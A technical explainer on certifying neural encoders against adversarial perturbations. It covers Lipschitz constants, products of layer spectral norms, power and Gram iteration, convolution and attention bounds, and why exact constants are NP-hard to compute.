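# Certified bounds on how much a neural encoder's output can change: spectral norms and randomised smoothing

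## What does it mean to certify that an encoder's output changes little?

A neural encoder is a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a fixed-length vector of numbers, called its features. Other components then work from the features alone. An image search engine ranks photographs by how close their features are to those of the query, a copy-detection filter compares an upload's features with those of known pictures, and multimodal language models take in images through a vision encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP 2. A robustness certificate for an encoder is a proof that no perturbation of the input up to a given size moves the features by more than a given tolerance. There are two main ways to get one for a large network. The first is to bound how much each layer can stretch distances and multiply the bounds together. The second is to average the encoder's output over random noise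 added to the input.

A fault in the encoder affects everything downstream of it. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, split a model into an encoder and a decoder and point out that successful attacks on the final output usually distort the features passed between them. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that compares the features of three encoders. They produced pairs of images that look identical to a person but have a DreamSim distance as large as that between pictures of quite different things.

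### Small perturbations and adversarial examples

Calling a change small requires a norm to measure it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review the standard family, the p-norms, in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The p-norm of a perturbation δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives Euclidean length, and p = ∞ gives the largest entry in absolute value. Unless stated otherwise, ‖·‖ means the Euclidean norm here and pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a perturbation of norm 0.5 can change one value by half its range, or every value equally by about 0.009, which is a little over two of the usual 255 brightness steps.

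A proof is useful because tests with random noise can miss harmful perturbations that a deliberate search finds easily. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest δ that changes a classifier's label while keeping x + δ a valid image, and they found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network. On a small network for handwritten digits, the perturbations that reduced training accuracy to zero had an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or a Euclidean norm of about 1.6 over 784 pixels. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, which has a norm of about 2.8, caused no errors on the same network.

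The layer-by-layer bound comes from the same paper. If layer k never stretches the distance between two of its inputs by more than a factor L_k, then K layers in sequence never stretch it by more than L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K. Szegedy and colleagues calculated factors between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They concluded that small factors rule out adversarial examples, but that large factors do not show such examples exist. The claim about small factors holds only if they are small relative to the scale of the outputs.

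### Global and local Lipschitz constants

The overall stretching factor has a name. The global Lipschitz constant of an encoder f is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v.

The local Lipschitz constant at x is the smallest L for which the same inequality holds among inputs in a stated neighbourhood, usually the ball of some radius R around x. For a smooth function with one output, on a convex domain, the constant is simply the steepest slope anywhere in the domain. With many outputs, the largest spectral norm of the matrix of partial derivatives takes the place of the slope. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector.)

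The global and local constants can differ a lot even for a simple function. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is steepest at zero, and its global constant is 1/4. Earlier literature gave this constant as 1, which Luo and colleagues corrected. Between x = 4 and x = 6 the slope never exceeds about 0.018, so the local constant there is about 14 times smaller than the global one.

Deep networks show the same gap. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives a global bound that grows exponentially with depth, but notes that the slopes near a particular input may be far smaller. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that a network with a very large global constant can still be robust, since robustness depends only on how the output behaves near the samples. However, a local constant covers only perturbations inside the ball, so a certificate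 based on it can never extend beyond R, no matter how flat the encoder is inside the ball.

Computing either constant exactly is intractable for networks of ordinary size, but every certificate below remains true when L is any upper bound on the constant. Overestimating it shrinks the certified radius, while underestimating it makes the certificate false. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) order the options by size in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The product of layer factors is at least the global constant, which is at least the local one. Moving from the first to the last therefore gives larger certified radii, none of which exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

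### Three certificates from a known L

Suppose now that a valid L is in hand. The simplest certificate concerns the feature vector itself. If a downstream component tolerates a movement of t in the features, then no perturbation of norm up to

t / L

can exceed the tolerance, because ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ t. With L = 2 and t = 1 the certified radius is 0.5.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses this division. A prototype classifier labels an input by comparing its features with stored reference vectors, and one can often prove that the label stays the same when the features move by up to some radius. An unconstrained encoder may turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large change in the features, so without L this guarantee does not cover an attacker who edits pixels. Dividing the feature-space radius by L gives a radius within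 which changes to the input cannot change the label.

For a classifier with scores F₁, …, F_C, the relevant quantity is the margin M, the winning score minus its closest competitor. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, the label cannot change under perturbations smaller than

M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this. The √2 arises because the gap between the winning score F_y and a rival F_j is the dot product of F(x) with a vector of length √2, which has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A perturbation of size ε moves F(x) by at most Lε, so it changes the gap by at most √2 · L · ε. The margin is the smallest gap, so no gap can close while ε is below the margin divided by √2 · L. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up's by Lε/√2 each.

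When the classifier is a linear layer on top of an encoder, Tsuzuku and colleagues give a variant that is often better. Let L bound the encoder only, and let w_y and w_j be the weight vectors for the two classes. The gap between the two class scores then changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · L · ε. Classes with similar weight vectors get a larger radius for the same gap, because a change in the features shifts both scores by similar amounts. Ghazanfari and colleagues use the same effect in a task where the system must decide which of two candidate images looks more like a reference. Their encoder has L = 1 and features of length 1, and the certified radius is the difference between the two similarities divided by the distance between the candidates' features.

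The last certificate concerns direction. Search engines and vision-language models mostly compare features by cosine similarity, which ignores length. Let the clean features have norm m. After a perturbation of size ε, the new features lie somewhere in a ball of radius Lε around the old ones. Seen from the origin, the greatest possible angle between old and new occurs where a line from the origin just touches the ball. Line and radius meet there at a right angle, so the sine of the angle is Lε/m, and

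cosine similarity ≥ √(1 − (Lε/m)²), provided Lε < m.

If Lε is larger than m, the ball contains the origin and the new features may point in any direction. *SpatialPC* (2026), a paper on an unrelated training method, proves the underlying lemma algebraically. The lemma states that if a vector changes by at most r < 1 times its length, the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least √(1 − r²). The cosine equals this bound when the line from the origin along the new vector is tangent to the ball.

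If L = 1, m = 10 and ε = 0.5, the ratio Lε/m is 0.05 and the cosine similarity stays above √(1 − 0.0025), or about 0.999, so the angle is less than three degrees. If the features had norm 1 instead, with L unchanged, the same perturbation could turn them by 30 degrees and lower the cosine to 0.87. To keep the similarity above a chosen value c between 0 and 1, the perturbation can be as large as (m/L)√(1 − c²), which is about 4.4 for c = 0.9, L = 1 and m = 10.

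The comparison that matters is usually between the features and a third vector, such as the features of a stored photograph or a text prompt. *LORE* (2025) shows that if the features change by at most a fraction r of their own length, their cosine with any fixed vector changes by at most 2r, which is 0.1 in the worked example. The tangent argument improves this bound to about 0.05, since two unit vectors separated by less than three degrees are only about 0.05 apart. In a special case from Ghazanfari and colleagues, where L = 1 and the features have unit length, the cosine distance from an image to any other image changes by no more than the norm of the perturbation.

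### Why L means nothing without scale and separation

Each of the three formulas contains a ratio between L and a tolerance, a margin or a feature norm, so the value of L alone is uninformative. Dividing every feature by 100 divides L by 100, but it also divides the distances between the features of different images by 100, and any sensible tolerance must shrink to match. The norm m shrinks by the same factor, so the cosine bound does not change. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, a common practice in which a classifier's scores are divided by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy. This divides both the margin and L by that constant, so the certified radius stays the same.

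The extreme case is the constant encoder, which sends every input to the same vector. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so it satisfies any tolerance at any radius, but it is useless. A training procedure that rewards stability alone will push the encoder towards this solution. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions become optimal when the user of their method demands an extremely large certified radius.

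The important quantity is how far apart the encoder places inputs that ought to be distinct, relative to L. Suppose two images have features a distance D apart, and a component tells them apart by checking which of the two feature vectors is closer to that of a new input. The features of either image can move by D/2 before the answer may flip, so the certified radius is D/(2L). Training cannot raise this radius above half the pixel distance between the two images, because the encoder has to stretch that pixel distance into D, which makes L at least D divided by the pixel distance. An encoder reaches this limit only if it stretches the differences that matter by the full factor L.

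A large margin without a bound on L is just as uninformative. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, for two classifiers. The first, an ordinary 56-layer convolutional network called ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula M/(√2 · L), the ResNet's L must therefore be at least about 100. The second is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its constant is at most 1. Its certified radius at the same photograph is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. This is only one image, but it shows that a large margin is not reassuring by itself.

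### Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy

Researchers usually summarise a classifier by a single percentage at a fixed perturbation size ε, and three different percentages go by similar names. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every perturbation up to ε. Nobody can compute it for a large network. Certified robust accuracy counts the inputs that are correct and have a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy counts those that are still correct after a specified attack has tried to break them. As Chiron and colleagues set out, the three always stand in the same order:

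certified ≤ true ≤ empirical.

A certified radius may be smaller than the real one, so certification misses some robust inputs, while an attack may miss a perturbation that works, so some fragile inputs are counted as robust. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 150 of those, and a certifier certifies 600. The true robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 75%, and neither method settles whether the 150 images in between are robust. A wide gap may come from a weak certificate or a weak attack, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which. These bounds are guaranteed only if both figures describe the same network, test images and norm, which is worth checking when they come from different papers.

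Certificates can be deterministic or probabilistic. A valid bound on L gives a deterministic certificate. A single pass through the network yields the margin, and the guarantee holds with certainty. Randomised smoothing replaces a network by its average or majority output over Gaussian noise. Its certificate is probabilistic because in practice one has to estimate that output from a finite number of noisy copies. Brau and colleagues count this among the method's drawbacks, since higher confidence takes more samples. A certificate at 99.9% confidence carries a risk of at most one in a thousand that an unlucky draw of noise produced a false guarantee. People easily misread this as meaning that one perturbation in a thousand may succeed. Unless the draw was unlucky, every perturbation within the radius fails against the smoothed network, but the original network gets no guarantee.

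Neither kind of certificate shows that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that the prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong classifier can have a large certified radius within which it stays wrong. They also distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives an input's distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be very small.

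Certified robust accuracy deals with part of this problem by counting only correct predictions, but it can't be applied to an encoder on its own, which predicts no labels. An encoder that discards colour could have strong certificates for photographs of traffic lights and still give red and green lights nearly the same features. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore has to test separately whether the features distinguish what the task requires.

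## How do layer spectral norms combine into a Lipschitz bound?

All the certificates above need an upper bound on L. The usual choice is the product bound, which multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants and can be computed from the weights alone.

The proof follows two inputs through the network. Let the encoder apply layers f₁, f₂, …, f_K in turn, with Lipschitz constants L₁, …, L_K, and let u_k and v_k be what the inputs u and v have become after layer k. By the definition of L₁,

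‖u₁ − v₁‖ ≤ L₁‖u − v‖.

Layer 2 receives u₁ and v₁, so

‖u₂ − v₂‖ ≤ L₂‖u₁ − v₁‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖u − v‖.

After K layers the distance is at most L_K ⋯ L₂L₁‖u − v‖. This holds for any u and v, so the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most the product L_K ⋯ L₂L₁. The two are equal only if some difference between inputs reaches every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. This seldom happens, so the product is usually larger than the true constant. The argument also works if each L_k is only an upper bound on its layer's Lipschitz constant, but it fails if any layer has no finite constant.

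### The constant of each layer type

A dense layer computes Wx + b. For two inputs u and v, the bias b cancels and the outputs differ by W(u − v), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly the spectral norm ‖W‖. A convolution is also linear, so its constant is the spectral norm of the very large matrix that describes its action on a whole image. Most activation functions act on each number separately, so their constant is their steepest slope. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, has a constant of 1.

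The table collects these constants with others that Tsuzuku and colleagues and Luo and colleagues derive.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant, or an upper bound on it |
|---|---|
| Dense | ‖W‖ |
| Convolution | spectral norm of the full operator |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Max pooling | √n, where n is the largest number of windows sharing a pixel |
| Average pooling | √(n / pixels per window) |
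| Batch normalisation, after training | largest value of \|γᵢ\| / √(σᵢ² + ε) |
| Residual block x + g(x) | 1 + L_g |
| Concatenation of g(x) and h(x) | √(L_g² + L_h²) |

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in transformers. Its maximum slope is slightly above 1, which over twelve layers multiplies the bound by about 4.3, so treating GELU as 1-Lipschitz would make the bound invalid.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. That value cannot change by more than the largest change inside the window, so pooling over separate windows has Lipschitz constant 1. When windows overlap, one altered pixel can affect several outputs. The standard ResNet image classifiers use 3×3 windows that move two pixels at a time, so up to four windows share a pixel. The bound is the square root of that number, √4 = 2. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*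 (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) omits the square root and gives 4, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

After training, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by √(σᵢ² + ε), where σᵢ² is a stored variance and ε a small constant, and multiplies by a learned γᵢ. A channel with γᵢ = 1 and σᵢ = 0.1 therefore stretches differences tenfold. Delattre and colleagues remark that researchers rarely count this factor, but Tsuzuku and colleagues found in their experiments that batch normalisation cancelled the effect of penalties on the neighbouring weights, and they recommend treating a convolution and the normalisation after it as one linear map. If the convolution stretches one channel by 10 and another by 1, and the normalisation multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the product of the separate norms is 10, but the combined map has norm 1.

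A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch g. If g has Lipschitz constant L_g, then by the triangle inequality the block's outputs for inputs u and v differ by at most ‖u − v‖ + L_g‖u − v‖, so the block's constant is at most 1 + L_g. If the network before the block has constant L, the bound after it is L(1 + L_g). Delattre and colleagues (2023) give the bound as L + L_g, which can be too small. For example, the map x ↦ 10x followed by the block z ↦ z + 2z has constant 30, but their formula gives 10 + 2 = 12.

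Luo and colleagues generalise the residual rule to any loop-free network whose branches add together. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add the products. Two residual blocks have four paths, which give the sum 1 + L_g + L_h + L_gL_h, equal to (1 + L_g)(1 + L_h).

### How depth compounds

Twelve layers with spectral norm 3 give a bound of 3¹² = 531,441. If a downstream component tolerates a change of 1 in the features, the certified radius is about 0.000002, while changing one pixel value by a single brightness step is a perturbation of about 0.004. Twelve residual blocks whose branches have constant 3 give a larger bound of 4¹², or nearly 17 million. If each layer has norm 1.1, the bound after twelve layers is about 3.1.

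Ordinary training does not keep spectral norms near 1. Delattre and colleagues measured the convolutions of ResNet-18, a small ResNet trained on ImageNet photos, and found norms from 1.21 to 17.60. Combining these by the residual rule gives a bound of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴, before counting pooling, batch normalisation or the final classifier.

Errors in the individual norms also compound. The same team tested several methods of bounding a convolution's norm by comparing the whole-network bounds they produced. One fast formula overestimated the norms of most ResNet-18 layers by a factor of two to eight, and the resulting network bound was 3 × 10¹⁰ times the reference value. For ResNet-152, the bound was about 10⁹⁶ times the reference value.

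### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A matrix stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions by fixed factors called its singular values, the largest of which is its spectral norm. Computing all the singular values of a large matrix is slow, so most software finds only the largest, by repeated multiplication. Power iteration produces estimates that approach the spectral norm from below, while those from Gram iteration approach it from above.

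For example, if the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values of W are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so its spectral norm, the larger of the two, is √45 ≈ 6.708. W stretches vectors most in the direction (1, 1).

Power iteration repeatedly turns a trial vector towards that direction:

1. Start from (1, 0). W sends it to (3, 4), which has length 5, so 5 is the initial estimate.
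2. Multiply (3, 4) by Wᵀ to get (25, 20), and rescale this to length 1, which gives about (0.781, 0.625).
3. Apply W to the rescaled vector. The result has length 6.672, the estimate after one step.

A further step gives 6.7078, while the true value is 6.7082. The estimate can never exceed the norm, because it is the factor by which one vector is stretched, and the norm is the largest such factor over all vectors. If the iteration starts from (1, −1), every step returns the same direction and the estimate stays at √5 ≈ 2.236. Implementations therefore start from a random vector, which avoids this exact failure but may still converge slowly.

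Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the norm is at least as large as the largest singular value. In this example, the squared entries add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the squared singular values add up to 45 + 5 = 50. The method then replaces the matrix with its Gram matrix, the product of its transpose with itself, which squares every singular value. Each repetition increases the largest singular value's share of the sum, and taking a higher root returns the result to the original scale.

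| Matrix | Sum of squared entries | Root | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 45 + 5 = 50 | square | 7.071 |
| WᵀW | 45² + 5² = 2,050 | fourth | 6.729 |
| (WᵀW)² | 45⁴ + 5⁴ = 4,101,250 | eighth | 6.708 |

The last estimate is still slightly high, at 6.7083. The matrix entries grow so fast that the program must rescale the matrix at each repetition and undo the rescaling at the end. If it doesn't undo the rescaling, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

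Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. Power iteration underestimated the spectral norm by an average of 3.3% after 10 steps and 0.14% after 100. Gram iteration overestimated it by less than 0.001% after 10 repetitions, in a similar time to 10 power steps. Each Gram repetition takes more computation than a power step because it multiplies whole matrices, but graphics processors do this efficiently.

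A certificate needs an upper bound. Gram iteration gives one at whatever step it stops, apart from rounding errors, but power iteration can give a value that is too low. This also happens with real weights. On one ResNet-18 layer, a published formula that is an upper bound in theory gave 2.03 when the original implementation evaluated it by power iteration, while the reference value was 2.05. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that power iteration can be corrected by adding an error term calculated from the last two steps. From a single random start, the corrected value is guaranteed to be an upper bound only with probability above about 20%, but taking the largest value from 128 starts reduces the chance of failure to below 10⁻¹².

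### The norm of a convolution

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Software stores only the kernel, which can be reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel. The spectral norm of that matrix is the most that the convolution can amplify a single patch. The most it can amplify a whole image can be larger, because neighbouring patches overlap and a change in one pixel affects several outputs at once.

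A 3×3 blur on one channel, whose nine weights are all 1/9, shows the difference. The reshaped kernel has norm 1/3. But the blur leaves a uniform image unchanged away from the borders, so on a large image the operator's norm is 1 or close to it. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the operator's norm always lies between the reshaped norm and √n times the reshaped norm, where n is again the number of windows that share a pixel. For a 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, √n = 3, so the blur is the worst case. Using reshaped norms for twelve such layers could understate the product by a factor of up to 3¹².

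Writing out the full matrix is rarely practical. A layer with 64 channels on a 56×56 grid has 200,704 inputs and as many outputs, so its matrix has about 40 billion entries. The Fourier transform makes this unnecessary when the convolution uses circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the image as if they were joined. Such a convolution changes the strength and phase of each wave pattern in the image but never turns one spatial frequency into another. The full matrix therefore splits into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. In the example, there are 56² = 3,136 small matrices, each 64×64. The spectral norm of the full matrix is the largest spectral norm among them.

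Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to all the small matrices in parallel. On ResNet-18 this took 0.04 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for full singular value decompositions, and the norms from the two methods agreed to within about 0.01.

Most encoders use zero padding instead, which surrounds the image with zeros. The matrix then no longer splits by frequency, and the circular value may be too high or too low. Consider a one-dimensional kernel that subtracts the previous number from each number. It amplifies a wave with a frequency of θ radians per step by 2 sin(θ/2), which peaks at 2 when the wave changes sign at every step. On a signal of length 4, the circular norm is 2 and the zero-padded norm is 1.88. On a signal of length 3, the alternating wave does not fit around the circle, so the circular norm is 1.73, while the zero-padded norm is 1.80.

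The circular norm can also fall below the zero-padding norm in a trained network. In the ResNet-18 measurements, one layer has a circular norm of 4.39, but power iteration with zero padding, which can only underestimate, gives 4.41. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) offers two remedies. The first multiplies the circular value by a correction factor that allows for peaks between the sampled frequencies. The correction is about 0.5% for a 3×3 kernel on a 224×224 image. The second applies Gram iteration directly to the kernel by convolving it with itself, which gives an upper bound for zero padding without a Fourier transform. The kernel's width grows from 3 to 5, 9 and 17 over successive iterations.

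Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, avoid the conversion by training the Fourier coefficients directly, so computing the exact norms takes almost no extra computation. They used these layers for some of the projections in small vision transformers, but describe the resulting margin certificates as diagnostics, "not robustness guarantees". Exact norms for the linear layers are not enough to bound a standard transformer, because the bound also depends on the operations between those layers.

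### Why attention and layer normalisation break the bound

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each into a vector, called a token. This step is a convolution whose windows do not overlap, so here the reshaped kernel does give the exact norm. The trouble starts with self-attention, which replaces each token by a weighted average over all the tokens. Writing tokens as row vectors, token i gives token j the score

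x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_K,

where W_Q, W_K and, below, W_V are learned matrices and d_K is a fixed dimension. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the vectors x_jW_V with those weights. The input thus determines both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), by Kim and colleagues, proves that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. Three one-dimensional tokens are enough to see why. Let them be 0, s and −s, and set all the learned matrices to 1. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it averages them equally and its output is 0. Now move it to a tiny value h. Its scores with the other two become hs and −hs, which shifts weight from −s towards s, and its output becomes approximately

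h(1 + 2s²)/3.

The output therefore moves (1 + 2s²)/3 times as far as the input, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. This ratio grows without limit, so no finite L covers every s. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the same feature, which is that a token at zero gives all the others equal weight, however far apart they are.

Layer normalisation causes a separate problem. It subtracts the mean of each token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on the input and may be close to zero. Batch normalisation divides by a stored number after training, so it avoids this problem. Layer normalisation maps the tokens (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are a hundred times as far apart. Brau and colleagues point out that this amplification grows without limit as the variation within a token approaches zero.

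Implementations of layer normalisation add a small ε to the variance before taking the square root, which limits each layer's gain to 1/√ε times its largest learned scale. With the common value ε = 10⁻⁵ and a scale of 1, the limit is about 316. A standard vision transformer with twelve blocks has 25 of these layers, and multiplying their limits gives 316²⁵, or more than 10⁶², which is too large to be a useful bound.

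### Bounded inputs and modified attention

The three-token example needs s to grow without limit, and pixel values cannot. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting attention to bounded inputs is no great limitation in practice, since real inputs are always bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?*, by Castin and colleagues (2024), gives an explicit constant for this case. If there are n tokens, each of norm at most R, the constant of one attention head is at most

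√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n), with A = W_KᵀW_Q/√d_K in their notation.

For large R, this bound grows with R² and with the square root of n. In a typical vision transformer with 197 tokens, assuming ‖W_V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, the bound is about 54 if the tokens have norm at most 1. Layer normalisation without a learned scale or shift gives tokens with 768 entries a norm of about √768 ≈ 28, which raises the bound to about 37,000 for a single head in a single layer. Layer normalisation provides the bounded inputs that attention needs, but it also has a very large constant of its own.

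A more recent formula, which Luo and colleagues attribute to Yudin and colleagues (2025), uses the actual attention weights. Its largest term vanishes when each token's attention is entirely on a single token, because small changes in the scores then hardly affect the average. But a certificate must bound that term at every point of the perturbation ball, not just at the clean input.

Another approach is to change the score. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance −‖x_iW_Q − x_jW_K‖² and prove that the resulting attention is Lipschitz if W_Q and W_K are equal, though it is not for arbitrary W_Q and W_K. In the three-token example, the weights on s and −s now shrink like e^(−s²), faster than s² grows, so the slope at 0 never exceeds 1.7. However, the bound increases with the number of tokens, which Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, give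 as a reason why a tight bound is hard to obtain in practice.

LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Brau and colleagues discuss, replaces every problematic component. It computes attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity, normalises each token by centring it without dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplies each residual branch by a small weight. The small weights greatly reduce the product of the blocks' bounds. Twelve blocks whose branches have Lipschitz constant 1 give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096, but weighting each branch by 1/12 reduces the bound to (1 + 1/12)¹², or about 2.6. According to Brau and colleagues, such designs have so far been more useful for stable training than for certification.

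One can also limit the weights throughout training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) does this for language models by constraining the weight matrices and using Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a fixed spectral norm. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on text by Shakespeare. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. We can infer little about the model's real sensitivity from this upper bound, and it is too large to give a useful certificate. The constrained models trained without layer normalisation, however, which removes one of the two obstacles.

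### Has anyone certified a transformer as well as a convolutional network?

Brau and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has used Lipschitz bounds to certify a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so attention doesn't prevent its use.

Two recent vision models would contradict Brau and colleagues only if "transformer" included models without attention. *LipShiFT* describes its model as a certifiably robust vision transformer, but the model imitates attention by shifting some channels to neighbouring positions. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports better clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on four image datasets, including ImageNet, with a design that scales to a billion parameters. The design borrows from the overall layout of transformers but has no convolutions. It also leaves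 out attention, on the grounds that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Its layers mix information between positions by rotations and shifts, which preserve length and so have Lipschitz constant 1. These results show that certification at scale does not depend on convolutions.

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, cited in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), may challenge the claim more directly. Judging by its title, it keeps self-attention and limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed for now, because it would be wrong if these transformers matched the certified accuracy of convolutional networks at the same radii and on the same datasets.

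## Why is the product of spectral norms loose, and how far can it be tightened?

The product bound usually exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, for several reasons. Some of the excess can be removed with little computation, but no efficient method can remove all of it.

### Directions that do not line up

Let diag(a, b) be the layer that multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Suppose a network applies diag(3, 0.1) and then diag(0.1, 3). Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the first coordinate is multiplied by 3 and then by 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and then by 3, so the two layers together shrink every vector to 0.3 of its length, and the bound is 30 times too large. Six such pairs make a twelve-layer network with the same product bound as the earlier example, 531,441, but a true constant of 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007.

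The product bound is loose because of layers that stretch some directions much more than others. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove a version of this for linear networks whose square layers multiply to the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. For these networks, the product bound is also 1 if and only if every layer stretches all directions equally.

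### Inactive neurons and biases

A ReLU that never switches on blocks every change that reaches it, but its weights still count in the product. Kuang and colleagues give this two-layer example:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 10⁶. Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

A second construction of theirs makes the constant depend on a neuron deeper in the network. Let v be the value of some earlier neuron, and let

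z = α ReLU(h − l − ReLU(v − l)), with l < h.

This output has slope −α in v when v is between l and h, and is constant otherwise. If α is a million, the network may be a million times more sensitive when some input can bring v into that interval than when none can. Finding the network's Lipschitz constant therefore requires knowing which values the earlier neurons can take.

Biases matter for the same reason, and they drop out of the product bound completely. Consider

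f(x) = ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂).

The incoming weights (1, 1) and the outgoing weights (1, −1) both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2 for any biases. If b₁ = b₂, the two neurons cancel and the true constant is 0. If the biases differ, only one neuron is on over some interval, where the slope is 1 or −1, so the true constant is 1. With 100 neurons arranged in such pairs, the product bound is 100, while the true constant can be 0 or 50 depending only on the biases.

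### Rescaling a ReLU network

For any positive α, ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. In a network of two 2×2 identity layers with a ReLU between them, rescaling the first neuron this way changes the weight matrices to diag(0.01, 1) and diag(100, 1). The product bound rises from 1 to 100, although the function is the same. Kuang and colleagues conclude that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent whose product bound is arbitrarily large.

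One can also use this freedom to tighten the bound, by searching for the rescaling with the smallest product. For example, if a ReLU sits between diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3), the product bound is 9. Rescaling the two hidden neurons by 0.1 and 3 turns the layers into diag(0.3, 0.3) and the identity, which lowers the bound to the correct value of 0.3. But rescaling acts on one neuron at a time, so it cannot in general fix a mismatch between directions that mix several neurons.

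### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is linear on each region of input space where no neuron switches on or off. Its slope there is the matrix

W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D_k is diagonal, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all the regions. A network with 200 hidden neurons has up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, on/off patterns, and only some of them occur for any input.

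Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. No algorithm can therefore do it in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. For deep networks, the problem is hard even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) translates MAX-2SAT, the hard problem of satisfying as many two-variable conditions as possible, into finding the steepest slope of a ReLU network with one input. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces, but their number can grow exponentially with depth. The paper uses this translation to prove that the constant of a related kind of optimisation problem is hard even to approximate beyond a certain accuracy.

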